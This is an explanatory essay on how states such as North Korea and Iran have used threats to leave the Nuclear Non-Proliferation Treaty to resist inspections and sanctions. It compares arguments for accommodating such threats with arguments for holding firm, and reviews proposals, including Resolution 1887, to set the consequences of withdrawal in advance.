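# Threats to withdraw from treaties as a defence against inspections and sanctions

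## What it means to threaten to leave a treaty

An exit threat is a statement or act by which a treaty member signals that it will leave if other members press it to comply. The best-known cases concern the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, under which every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after inspectors asked to see more than it had shown them. Iranian officials have repeatedly raised the possibility of leaving since 2020. Other governments have similarly threatened to leave international courts. All of these governments were reacting to enforcement pressure, meaning demands for inspection, findings of non-compliance, referral to a higher body such as the UN Security Council, or sanctions.

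These threats are awkward to answer because leaving is usually legal. Most modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause, an article that lets members leave and sets the conditions. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) found such clauses in agreements on trade, human rights, the environment, arms control and intellectual property. A state seldom needs anyone's consent to leave, and often it only has to send a letter. A state suspected of cheating can therefore try to stop a lawful investigation by threatening to use its own legal right to leave. The other members then have to choose between keeping the suspect in the treaty, perhaps under weaker inspection, and letting it leave and face no inspection.

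Governments tolerate this because withdrawal clauses work as insurance. According to Helfer, states join more readily, and accept deeper commitments, when they know they can leave if the treaty turns out badly for them. But a member can also invoke the clause, or credibly threaten to, as soon as compliance becomes inconvenient. Omitting the clause only partly solves this problem. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules on treaties, members normally may not leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal. Indonesia nevertheless left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union had earlier left the World Health Organization, though both later returned.

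### How the NPT's withdrawal clause works

Article X(1) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives each party a right to withdraw if "it decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered the country's "supreme interests". The events must concern nuclear weapons and their spread, and the harm must reach the state's supreme interests, a phrase that the treaty does not define.

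The leaving state must then notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. During this notice period, the state is still a member bound by the treaty, and inspectors keep their rights of access. The notice must also identify the events that the state "regards as" having put its supreme interests at risk. Article X requires no further step, such as a vote on the departure.

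Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped to negotiate the NPT, trace the wording of its withdrawal clause in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States wanted the 1963 treaty to list specific grounds for leaving, including another party's failure to meet its obligations. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general right based on national sovereignty, and "extraordinary events" was the compromise. When Washington and Moscow reused the clause for the NPT, they added the requirement that a withdrawing state give its reasons and notify the Security Council. Brazil objected that the Council should have no role in withdrawal from a treaty. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace.

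Lawyers still disagree about what those additions achieved. Bunn and Timerbaev think that the Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are good enough. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the Council could even order a state to remain a party until it has settled the dispute over its compliance. Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues instead that each state judges its own extraordinary events, subject only to a duty of good faith, and that others may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it. His evidence is the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had a nearly identical clause. The United States cited a changed world more than any particular event, and no state, including Russia, challenged its right to withdraw.

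Joyner has the better case on the wording. "It decides" and "it regards" both refer to the leaving state, and Helfer reads the withdrawal clauses of arms control treaties in general the same way. The missile treaty is weaker evidence because it had only two parties and, as Bunn and Rhinelander point out, gave the Security Council no role. The Council's power to act against threats to the peace comes from the UN Charter, so it has that power whichever reading of Article X is correct. To use it, the Council needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In 1993 China would agree to nothing stronger than a call on North Korea to admit inspectors. A state thinking of leaving therefore has less to fear from the wording of Article X than from agreement among the permanent members, and proposals to tighten the article have so far not changed that.

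### What inspectors can ask for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance with the NPT. Article III requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, measure the material themselves, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material the state has failed to declare.

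On routine inspections, the agency's staff may enter only "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed beforehand, and a state is unlikely to hide anything there. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week for others, although the agency may carry out some inspections unannounced.

The IAEA can seek more access than routine inspections give it through special inspections and the Additional Protocol. A special inspection is made in addition to routine ones or covers more places. The agency can request one when the state's explanations and routine visits leave a doubt unresolved. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the wider access. If the matter is essential and urgent, the agency's Board of Governors can demand that the state act without delay, but inspectors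 still cannot force their way in. The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, after the agency had learned of undeclared material and activities in some states that already had comprehensive agreements. Only states with a protocol in force have to meet its requirements to report more of their nuclear-related work and admit inspectors to more places, in some cases at two hours' notice.

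If the doubts grow stronger, the Board, which has 35 member states, can make a non-compliance finding, which is a decision that the state has violated its safeguards agreement. The Board then calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Snapback was the procedure for restoring Security Council sanctions on Iran under a different agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. The Council had lifted the sanctions as part of the deal. A participant could start snapback by notifying the Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Iran's friends on the Council therefore could not use a veto to protect it, as they could when new sanctions were proposed.

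Apart from snapback, most of these measures depend on the state remaining in the treaty. A standard safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts as long as the state is party to the treaty, so a completed withdrawal also ends the inspectors' right to enter. According to Joyner, leaving would appeal to Iran because it would remove the main legal basis for calling its nuclear programme unlawful and put Iran in the same position as India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined.

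### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

Scholars of international relations often call both leaving a treaty and cheating on it "defection". Helfer's central argument is that this hides real differences. Cheating is often secret, while a state that leaves must announce it. A state that breaks a treaty remains a member, so other members may suspend their own obligations towards it or bring it before any tribunal the treaty provides. A state that follows the treaty's rules for leaving puts its future conduct beyond those remedies. It also loses its seat at conferences and on monitoring bodies, and so any say in how the rules develop.

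Withdrawal protects a state only if it meets the conditions for leaving. According to Helfer, an attempt to withdraw that doesn't meet them has no legal effect, and a state that stops complying anyway is still a member and is in breach of the treaty. Joyner, however, follows the legal scholar Masahiko Asada in arguing that late or incomplete notice is a wrong in itself but does not invalidate the withdrawal.

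Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from performing the treaty once the withdrawal takes effect, but it does not change obligations and legal situations that arose earlier. A state that diverted plutonium while it was a member remains responsible for having done so. However, the remaining members would have to prove the old violation after losing the access that might have let them do so, and for a state with something to hide, that loss may be the main reason to leave.

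A state that leaves a treaty can still face pressure from outside it. Helfer quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who said in 2003 that quitting the NPT "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". But such sanctions are hard to organise, because each government would rather another bore the burden. The United States has laws that allow it to punish states for ignoring international whaling rules, even if they have left the whaling convention, but when Helfer wrote, it had never used those laws against a whaling state. He expects outside sanctions mainly where the stakes are very high, as with the NPT.

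Helfer also suggests that leaving a treaty may do little harm to a state's reputation if the state seldom leaves treaties and explains its reasons when it does. That seems right for a government that drops an outdated labour convention, but it is much less convincing for one that claims its supreme interests are in danger just as inspectors ask to see a particular building. Helfer treats leaving and cheating mostly as alternatives, but in the hard cases a state may be leaving to hide its cheating.

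### Threats that seek reform and threats that deter enforcement

Many threats to leave have nothing to do with cheating. Helfer, borrowing a term from the economist Albert Hirschman, describes them as a way for a dissatisfied member to gain "voice". In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to change how they behaved, and it later rejoined both. It also filed a notice of withdrawal from the Warsaw Convention, which governed airlines' liability for accidents, but took the notice back before it came into effect, after obtaining the changes it wanted.

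A state that threatens to leave a treaty to block enforcement wants only one inquiry dropped or one set of sanctions lifted, whereas a reformer wants a rule or an organisation to change for everybody and can say so openly in the hope that other members agree. Even if the other members give way to a state under investigation, the accusation against it remains. Early precedents include Germany, Italy and Japan, which all left the League of Nations in the years before the Second World War. Helfer notes that they thereby avoided even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose.

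A threat meant to reform a treaty can be difficult to tell apart from one meant to block enforcement, because states under investigation tend to complain about the investigators. North Korea's 1993 notice cited a lack of impartiality among IAEA inspectors, as well as an American and South Korean military exercise. Joyner records Iran's complaint that Western governments had turned the agency into their own tool. Such grievances may be sincere, and some may be justified. A threat is at least partly about reform if new inspection procedures for all members would satisfy the state, but it is a defence against enforcement if the state would accept only an end to its own case.

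### From loose talk to exit

Exit threats also differ in how far they commit the government that makes them. The least committing is loose talk, as when a newspaper close to the government, a retired official or a single legislator publicly questions whether membership is worthwhile. Such talk carries almost no risk for the government, which can disown it the next day, and it leaves little record. The treaty databases that Helfer used record departures but not threats, so threats are much harder to count.

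The next kind of threat is a conditional statement, which names the pressure and the consequence. Sadegh Kharrazi, a former Iranian deputy foreign minister whom Joyner quotes, wrote that if the West kept denying Iran's rights, "Iran has no choice but to reconsider its membership in that treaty". The condition is clear, but a promise to "reconsider" is weaker than a promise to leave. Kharrazi was also no longer in office, so his statement carried less weight than the same words from a serving foreign minister would.

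A threat to leave a treaty can take the form of a bill in the state's parliament. How much the bill adds to the threat depends on who holds the power to withdraw, which varies between countries. Helfer reports the conventional view that the president can take the United States out of a treaty without Congress. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, but a government may find it useful to point to a parliament that it says it cannot control.

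Formal notice of withdrawal is the first step that has effects in international law. It has to be in writing, and if the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed it, the other parties may ask for proof of the signer's authority. Once a state has given notice, it leaves the treaty when the notice period ends without having to do anything more.

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. The state then returns to ordinary membership and must give a fresh notice if it changes its mind again. Suspending a notice, which means halting it before it takes effect without cancelling it, is more ambiguous, and Article 68 does not provide for it. North Korea halted its notice in 1993 with one day of the three months left, and in 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only that remaining day. Bunn and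 Timerbaev saw grounds to challenge the claim, but noted that far more than three months had passed by the time they wrote. If other members tolerate such a claim, the state can remain in the treaty for years while keeping the power to leave at a day's notice, and the Security Council loses the three months in which it was supposed to consult.

The final step is to leave the treaty. In 2003, North Korea became the first state to leave the NPT. A government can skip earlier steps, and it can back down from any step until the notice period runs out. After that it can no longer threaten to leave, but it can still bargain over the terms on which it might return.

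## Give way or hold firm: two answers to a threat to leave

When a member under suspicion threatens to leave a treaty, the other members can accommodate it, by easing enforcement pressure or offering benefits to keep it in, or they can hold firm and continue inspections and sanctions. Much of the debate over these two responses grew out of American dealings with North Korea. After North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, American diplomats led by Robert Gallucci persuaded it to suspend the notice in June. In 1994 the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The same debate has since arisen over Iran.

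### The case for accommodation

Supporters of accommodation argue that inspectors learn something about a member's nuclear programme even from partial inspections, and may learn nothing if the state leaves the treaty. In Frontline's *Robert Gallucci*, a 2003 interview for American public television, Gallucci said that negotiators should ask what they can monitor and whether they would detect cheating. If they would not, he said, the question is "are you still better off with the deal than without it?" Gallucci believed that North Korea had cheated on the Agreed Framework by secretly working on uranium enrichment, but still thought the deal worth making. He estimated that without it North Korea would have had more than 100 nuclear weapons. On this view, negotiators should assume that the other government wants nuclear weapons and look for terms that make sense anyway.

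Negotiators have to set priorities when they offer such terms. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, explain that the Clinton administration cared most about stopping North Korea from separating more plutonium, so it resisted pressure to make the talks depend on missiles or conventional forces too. When it had to choose, it took early limits on future plutonium over immediate special inspections, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The three negotiators accept that some deals are worse than none, such as one that leaves a cheat ready to break out and gain an instant military advantage. A good deal makes the United States safer every day the other side complies and leaves it little worse off if the other side cheats. By that standard, a bare promise to remain a member is worth very little unless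 the state also stops some dangerous activity in the meantime.

Supporters of accommodation also fear that one exit will lead to others. Quinones, the American note-taker at the 1993 talks, recalls in *VOA Note #13* (2008) that Washington worried other states would follow North Korea out and the whole non-proliferation system would begin to unravel. In 1995 the NPT's members were due to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or let it lapse, and Wit and his co-authors write that a failure to contain North Korea would have seriously damaged the system just as they met. North Korea was still a member when they met, with its freeze under inspection, and they extended the treaty by consensus. Nobody can know whether a North Korean exit would have changed that result.

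A threat to leave may also be an attempt to open a negotiation. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) studied withdrawals since 1914 and concluded that leaving is often a last attempt to bargain, after votes and ordinary diplomacy have failed. They advise the remaining members not to treat an announced withdrawal as settled. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, which leaders can use to consider reforms already under discussion.

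North Korean officials seemed to want a negotiation. Hayes (1993), in *Opening Gambits*, reports nearly eight hours of talks in Pyongyang that May with Kim Yong Sun, a powerful North Korean politician. Kim asked for better relations with the United States and an end to what North Korea saw as an American nuclear threat, and said that inspections would be worthless without confidence between the two countries. If he was sincere, a response that dealt only with inspections would not have addressed the reasons for the threat.

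The advice from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas fits some threats better than others. Their examples are mostly quarrels over policy and money, such as the American threat in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which ended with lower costs for the United States. They also say that some demands would benefit one country at the expense of most others, and that members may do better to let that country leave. A country's demand to drop an investigation into its own conduct comes close to this.

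Few supporters of accommodation want to offer benefits alone. According to Wit and colleagues, a government that receives only offers will conclude that the other side is more desperate for a deal than it is and ask for more, while one that receives only threats gains nothing from complying except an end to the pain. In 1994 the Clinton administration therefore sought UN sanctions and reinforced its troops in South Korea while looking for a way for North Korea to back down without humiliation. Clinton kept asking for such an "escape valve". Suspending the withdrawal notice in 1993 had served a similar purpose, because it spared North Korea from having to cancel its withdrawal outright. Quinones credits the idea to Li Yong-ho, a North Korean diplomat.

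A more recent proposal for Iran took the same form. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. In *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, Grajewski (2025) warned that Iran might respond by leaving the NPT and urged Washington to seek a six-month extension of the procedure. Under this plan, Iran would let inspectors back in to verify its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would promise not to attack Iranian nuclear sites as long as Iran cooperated. One option was to lower the ceiling on enrichment from about 60 per cent in the first month to 20 per cent by the third and 3.67 per cent by the sixth.

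Grajewski's plan would have eased the pressure on Iran without removing it. Snapback, the power to restore sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto, was due to expire that October. Extending it would have preserved that power and given Iran a reason to cooperate until the new deadline.

### The case for holding firm

Ten days after North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal, Fisher (1993), in *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found "little comfort" in the news. Fisher's main complaint was that North Korea had not pledged to let inspections resume. Quinones, the American note-taker, gave a more favourable account, but wrote it fifteen years later. It records a North Korean promise to "maintain full scope safeguards", which the Americans took to include routine inspections. Hayes, who defended the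 talks, wrote in July 1993 that the joint statement restated the issues and committed the two governments only to keep talking, which supports Fisher.

Fisher feared that North Korea was using the talks to gain time to build a bomb, and cited its record. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted no inspectors until 1992, and it stopped them once they found signs of undeclared plutonium. It had also failed to carry out a 1991 agreement on mutual inspections with South Korea, although the United States had removed its tactical nuclear weapons from the South to support the agreement.

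*Reprieve but not a pardon*, a 1993 article in the journal *Arms Control Today*, welcomed the suspension because it "buys time" to bring North Korea into compliance. Fisher distrusted the suspension for almost the same reason. Who gains from a delay depends on what happens at the reactor during the talks. Wit and his co-authors, who favour negotiation, agree with Fisher that time helps North Korea if its programme keeps running, because every day adds to its nuclear capability and therefore its bargaining power.

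Fisher wanted to set a deadline of the end of July for inspections to begin and, if North Korea refused, to have the United States organise wider pressure, including UN sanctions if necessary. Fisher opposed rewarding "piecemeal concessions" such as the return of inspectors, and thought better relations and trade should come only when North Korea ended its weapons programme. North Korea already had an obligation to the other members to allow those inspections. Rewarding a state for resuming its existing obligations gives it a reason to stop meeting them again.

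Ford makes a similar case about Iran in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department until January 2021, writes that Iran has threatened to leave unless other countries make what are in effect "extortion payments". Ford considers it especially important to deter withdrawal by a state caught breaking the treaty. Such a state has shown that it is on the way to a nuclear weapon, and its dishonesty makes it hard to believe that its supreme interests are in danger. Ford would also deter withdrawal by states that use it to win sanctions relief, or that want nuclear weapons for status.

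Ford would make an exception if American alliances collapsed and a country such as Estonia or South Korea faced an overwhelming invasion. That country might truthfully say that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and it would be wrong to deny it the right to leave. Ford thinks that no country has yet made a serious case of this kind. Members can therefore hold firm and still respect the right to withdraw, provided they can tell a state whose survival is threatened from one that is escaping an investigation.

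Supporters of holding firm also worry about what other governments will learn. Hayes found American officials divided over this in 1993. Those responsible for East Asia urged caution towards North Korea, while those responsible for the global non-proliferation system wanted punitive sanctions. The second group understood that sanctions would do little to change North Korean policy and would hurt ordinary people, but argued that the next country to edge towards a bomb, such as Iran, had to expect painful sanctions. This argument is uncomfortable because North Koreans would suffer in order to influence another government, which might draw a different lesson or none.

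Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, objected to the Agreed Framework because he expected North Korea to demand more. Blackmail tends to continue, he said in Frontline's 2003 interviews, *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal*, and "the price goes up". A divided response may be enough to encourage a state, even if nobody makes concessions. *Snapback*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that disagreement among the permanent members of the Security Council would show Iran that it has powerful friends willing to shelter it from accountability.

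The last objection is that accommodation can preserve membership while giving away what makes membership useful. On the day North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal, its chief negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, privately told Gallucci that the North Korean military would never accept special inspections. Quinones records that Gallucci agreed not to use the term in any future statement or agreement. The Americans hoped that North Korea would eventually have to give inspectors full access. The 1994 agreement referred instead to satisfying the IAEA's needs. Fisher could hardly have known of the private promise, but it supports the complaint. The IAEA's request for special inspections had led to the crisis, and North Korea got the phrase removed from the talks by threatening to leave.

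### How each side answers the other

Gallucci answered the charge of blackmail by asking critics in the Senate what they would do if negotiations failed. Most wished that the United States had given less and received more, but only John McCain gave a clear answer, which was that he would then prefer force. William Perry, then defence secretary, told Frontline that the fiercest opponents hoped to bring down the North Korean government through economic pressure, which he was convinced would fail. Stephen Bosworth, a former ambassador to South Korea who had led the organisation building the promised reactors, says in Frontline's *Interviews* that "much of diplomacy is rewarding bad behavior" and that the aim is to stop the worst of it while giving up as little as possible.

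Sanctions were a risky middle course too. Kang had warned Gallucci that North Korea would treat UN sanctions as a breach of the Korean War armistice, and therefore an act of war. Hayes doubted they would work anyway, because China would not let North Korea collapse on its border. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, which criticises what it calls a "crime-and-punishment" strategy, concludes that the United States nearly stumbled into war.

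Conservative critics also complained that the United States had given something away in June 1993 and received nothing. Hayes calls this a misreading, since neither government had made a firm commitment and North Korea had backed down first. According to Quinones, Washington already made the same offer of no nuclear first strike to every member of the NPT. These points answer the critics well, but Hayes's argument also supports much of Fisher's, because a bargain without firm commitments gains only time.

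Supporters of holding firm reply that the United States wasted the time. Perle argued that it should have treated the Agreed Framework as fragile and strengthened its position in Korea while the deal lasted, but that it had done very little. It then faced much the same choice in 2003, arguably in worse conditions. Perle suggested that a precision strike might have been possible in 1994 but admitted he had not studied one, so Gallucci's question about the alternative remains mostly unanswered. Thomas Hubbard, who was ambassador to South Korea when Frontline conducted its interviews, called the deal both the best available and a failure. It had frozen the plutonium programme but had not achieved its purpose of ending North Korea's pursuit of nuclear weapons, which continued with uranium.

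Each side also accuses the other of encouraging more states to leave. The political scientist Stefanie Walter calls this kind of conflict an accommodation dilemma. A harsh response can do immediate harm, while a soft one can damage the reputation of those who give way and invite further challenges. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that voters favour compromise when the immediate harm from a harsh response seems greater, and a hard line when the long-run risks of giving way seem greater. When both are serious, voters' preferences become more moderate. Both are clearly serious when a suspected nuclear proliferator threatens to leave a treaty.

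Research on international organisations gives some support to those who would hold firm. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one withdrawal does not normally lead to others. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* adds that a single member is seldom critical to an organisation's survival, and that the remaining members may band together. But the NPT could survive an Iranian exit and still fail in its purpose if Iran's neighbours then built nuclear weapons. Ford thinks that Saudi Arabia and Turkey might consider leaving, particularly if Iran went first, which is close to what Washington feared in 1993. Ford still concludes that other governments should increase the penalties for leaving instead of rewarding Iran for staying.

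### The facts in dispute

Both sides want to keep suspected states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and much of their disagreement is about facts, such as how often governments mean their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave international organisations. *Will U.S. Sanctions Snapback Force Iran Out of the NPT?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a senior Iranian official raised the possibility of leaving the NPT in 2018, before the United States left the nuclear deal. Iran stayed in the NPT after the US withdrawal. CSIS nevertheless warns against treating Iran's threats as empty, and an average across all kinds of organisations is a poor guide to how a government with a nuclear programme to protect will act. Analysts cited in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear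 non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) suggest that the threat may give Iran more leverage than leaving would. If they are right, Iran has good reason to keep making the threat without carrying it out.

The two sides also disagree about what concessions achieve. The case for accommodation depends on concessions producing something that inspectors can check, such as an idle reactor or a measured stock of uranium. Those who would hold firm predict delay, followed by larger demands. Recent Iranian statements could be read as such demands, but they are weak evidence that earlier concessions encouraged them. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports a September interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, tied Iran's decision on leaving the NPT to Washington's conduct. He also urged the United States to accept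 Iran's terms for ending the war between them, including the release of frozen assets and an end to a naval blockade. None of the terms in the report concerns inspections, and a country at war would probably make such demands whether or not it belonged to the NPT.

There is also disagreement about what happens when the other members ignore a threat. Grajewski expected that restoring sanctions could lead Iran to leave the NPT or stop cooperating with inspectors, and that either step would raise the risk of war. Supporters of holding firm expect a state to stay if leaving would harm it more than the sanctions do. The E3 moved to restore sanctions in August 2025, and in October 2026 Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* still described Iran as undecided about its membership. So after more than a year Iran had not formally left, though this alone does not show how much inspectors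 could still see.

A state may not need to leave a treaty to escape inspection. Iran had severely restricted the IAEA since 2021, and even more so after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. Grajewski thought Iran's threat to leave might be a bluff, partly because these restrictions meant that a formal exit might change little in practice. If so, other governments would gain almost nothing from a concession that secures only Iran's continued membership, and they should tie any benefit to access for inspectors. They would also have to treat a member's exclusion of inspectors as seriously as a withdrawal. Grajewski still expected a formal exit to have enormous political effects, because it would probably end diplomacy and strengthen calls in Israel and the West for an attack. Iran therefore has a reason to remain a member even while it keeps inspectors out.

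## Fixing the price of leaving in advance, and the case for free exit

Accommodation and holding firm are both responses to a threat already made, when the consequences of leaving are still negotiable. A third view is that members should settle those consequences beforehand, under rules that apply to any state. A government considering withdrawal would then know what it stood to lose, and the other members would have little left to bargain away. North Korea's departure from the NPT in 2003 prompted most of the proposals for such rules.

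Most supporters of this view accept that they can't abolish the right to leave. Goldschmidt (2020), who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, argues in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* that because nobody can deny members that right, dissuading them from using it is even more important. Horn (2005), in *NPT Article X*, a statement of the American position at that year's NPT review conference, also called withdrawal a sovereign right, but added that the remaining members have a sovereign right to consider how a withdrawal affects their own security. Germany went further in 2004 and proposed that a state in breach of the treaty should not be able to withdraw.

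### Security Council review of every notice

Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, wanted the Security Council to announce that it would examine every future notice of withdrawal. The Council had done nothing in 2003, when North Korea claimed to owe it only one day's notice, and they feared other governments would conclude that leaving had no serious consequences. Under their plan, the Council would ask whether a state was leaving in order to make nuclear weapons. If so, it would decide whether the withdrawal threatened international peace and how to keep the state from building the weapons. It could delay the withdrawal, attach conditions to it, forbid it or authorise force.

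One possible condition was inspection. In 2004 a panel of former presidents and ministers, appointed by the UN secretary-general, recommended that a notice of withdrawal "should prompt immediate verification" of the state's compliance, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. Normally a notice starts a countdown to the end of inspections. Under the proposal, it would bring in inspectors before the state could leave, so giving notice would be much less useful to a government with something to hide.

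Bunn and Rhinelander could point to earlier cases of the Council making general policy. In 1992 the leaders of its member states declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2004 Resolution 1540 dealt with the danger that terrorists might acquire such weapons. But a promise to review a withdrawal does not settle what will happen afterwards. Any permanent member could still veto action, so a withdrawing state with a friend among them might face only a discussion. China had opposed action in 2003, as it had ten years earlier.

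### Sanctions decided beforehand

Goldschmidt (2010) proposed getting around the veto by having the Security Council adopt a binding resolution before a crisis. The resolution would list strong sanctions that would fall on Iran automatically if it produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Because the sanctions would need no further vote, a permanent member that wanted to protect Iran would have had to veto the resolution at the outset. Goldschmidt acknowledged that this had no precedent. Iran later enriched uranium to about 60 per cent, well into the highly enriched range, so the resolution would have triggered sanctions even though Iran stayed in the treaty.

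By 2020 Goldschmidt was proposing a general resolution instead. According to Ford, it would declare any notice of withdrawal a threat to international peace, the finding the Security Council must make before it can impose sanctions. A narrower version would cover only states that the IAEA had already found in violation of their safeguards. The resolution would also widen inspectors' powers whenever the IAEA made such a finding. The agency's Board cannot widen those powers itself. In September 2003 it called on Iran to suspend enrichment and give inspectors unrestricted access, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* explains that such a call becomes legally binding only if the Council adopts it.

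This general resolution would be less automatic than the 2010 plan. It would settle in advance that a withdrawal threatened peace, but the Council would still have to agree on the penalties, and any permanent member could veto them.

In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, an essay on the New Paradigms Forum website, Ford liked the idea of penalties that need no further vote but wondered whether the Council could legally create a binding mechanism before it had a known target. The essay also discusses a much harsher plan by another analyst, Ramberg, which would cut off a violator's international commerce in the third week and its commercial air travel in the fifth, impose a blockade in the seventh and begin military action in the ninth. Such a timetable might deter nobody, because governments unwilling to fight a war would look for a way to halt it, and the violator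 would expect them to.

Limiting the penalties to proven violators gives a suspected state a reason to leave before the IAEA's Board reaches a finding, and gives that state's friends on the Board a reason to delay one. Delay was already a problem when Bunn and Rhinelander wrote in 2005. The United States had repeatedly asked the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and the Board had chosen to wait for further inspections and for Iran's talks with three European governments.

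### Safeguards and equipment that outlast membership

Other proposals would keep safeguards in force after a state leaves the NPT. A standard safeguards agreement ends when membership does, but an older kind of IAEA agreement, which covers particular materials and facilities, does not depend on membership. Ford recommends that members agree now to have the older kind take over if they ever leave. Goldschmidt would require "irreversible" safeguards of this sort on every sensitive fuel-cycle facility, such as an enrichment plant, in a state that withdraws. He would also have the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, make such safeguards a condition of any nuclear sale.

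In 2004 France proposed that a state leaving the treaty should return the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others while a member. Horn suggested that exporting countries write a right of return into their supply agreements and treat a notice of withdrawal as sufficient reason to stop further supplies. Exporters had sold the equipment on the understanding that the buyer would stay in the treaty and accept inspections, so Horn argued that a buyer that abandoned those commitments should not keep the benefits. The IAEA's founding statute already contained a similar rule, which allows the agency to take back material and equipment supplied for its projects if a state violates its safeguards agreement and fails to correct the violation. In *No Easy Out*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Cirincione (2005) thought the American proposals could substantially reduce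 the chance that a state would leave and then make nuclear weapons.

How much a state would lose under these rules depends on how much it has imported. Bunn and Rhinelander were unsure what North Korea would have had to give up. Soviet nuclear assistance had begun in the 1950s, long before North Korea joined the NPT. The reactor that produced its plutonium copied a British one whose design was public, and the uranium probably came mostly from its own mines. Germany wanted to restrict know-how as well, but suppliers cannot take back knowledge they have already shared. Goldschmidt notes that the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan held information on centrifuges and weapon design in electronic form, which made it easier to spread. The threat of losing imports would therefore work better against countries that depend on foreign suppliers than against those most able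 to build a bomb by themselves.

Safeguards that continued after withdrawal would not physically keep inspectors in a country either. North Korea expelled them in December 2002, while still a member, and a government willing to do that could do it under any agreement. But expelling them after leaving would also be a violation, so the state could no longer say that it had lawfully ended its obligations. That would matter to Iran if Joyner is right that escaping the legal case against its nuclear programme is a large part of the appeal of leaving.

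### What Resolution 1887 required

The Security Council took up some of these ideas in Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009 at a special summit chaired by President Obama (McGrath and Savvidis, *UNSC Resolution 1887 Part 2*). The resolution encouraged exporters to secure the return of nuclear items if the buyer left the NPT, and urged them to sell only to countries that accepted permanent safeguards on what they bought. The Council also promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed as a member.

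These were recommendations and statements of intent. Ford stresses that the resolution is not binding, so exporters could leave their contracts as they were. The resolution did not declare withdrawal a threat to peace, set any penalty for it, or oblige a departing state to admit inspectors. Bunn and Rhinelander had asked for a promise to examine each withdrawal and got something close to it, but Goldschmidt did not get his main demand, which was for binding rules in advance. In 2022 Ford could find no other official action on any of the proposals governments had made.

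### The case for free exit

Some objections to these proposals would apply even if the Council could agree on them. Governments ratified a treaty that expressly let them leave, and Ford, who wants to deter almost all withdrawals, admits that there is "something anomalous" about changing the terms afterwards. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object more strongly. They consider the NPT unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while everyone else gives them up. Some add that they accepted the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 in return for disarmament that has not followed. In their view, new penalties would make it harder to leave a bargain that the nuclear powers have not kept.

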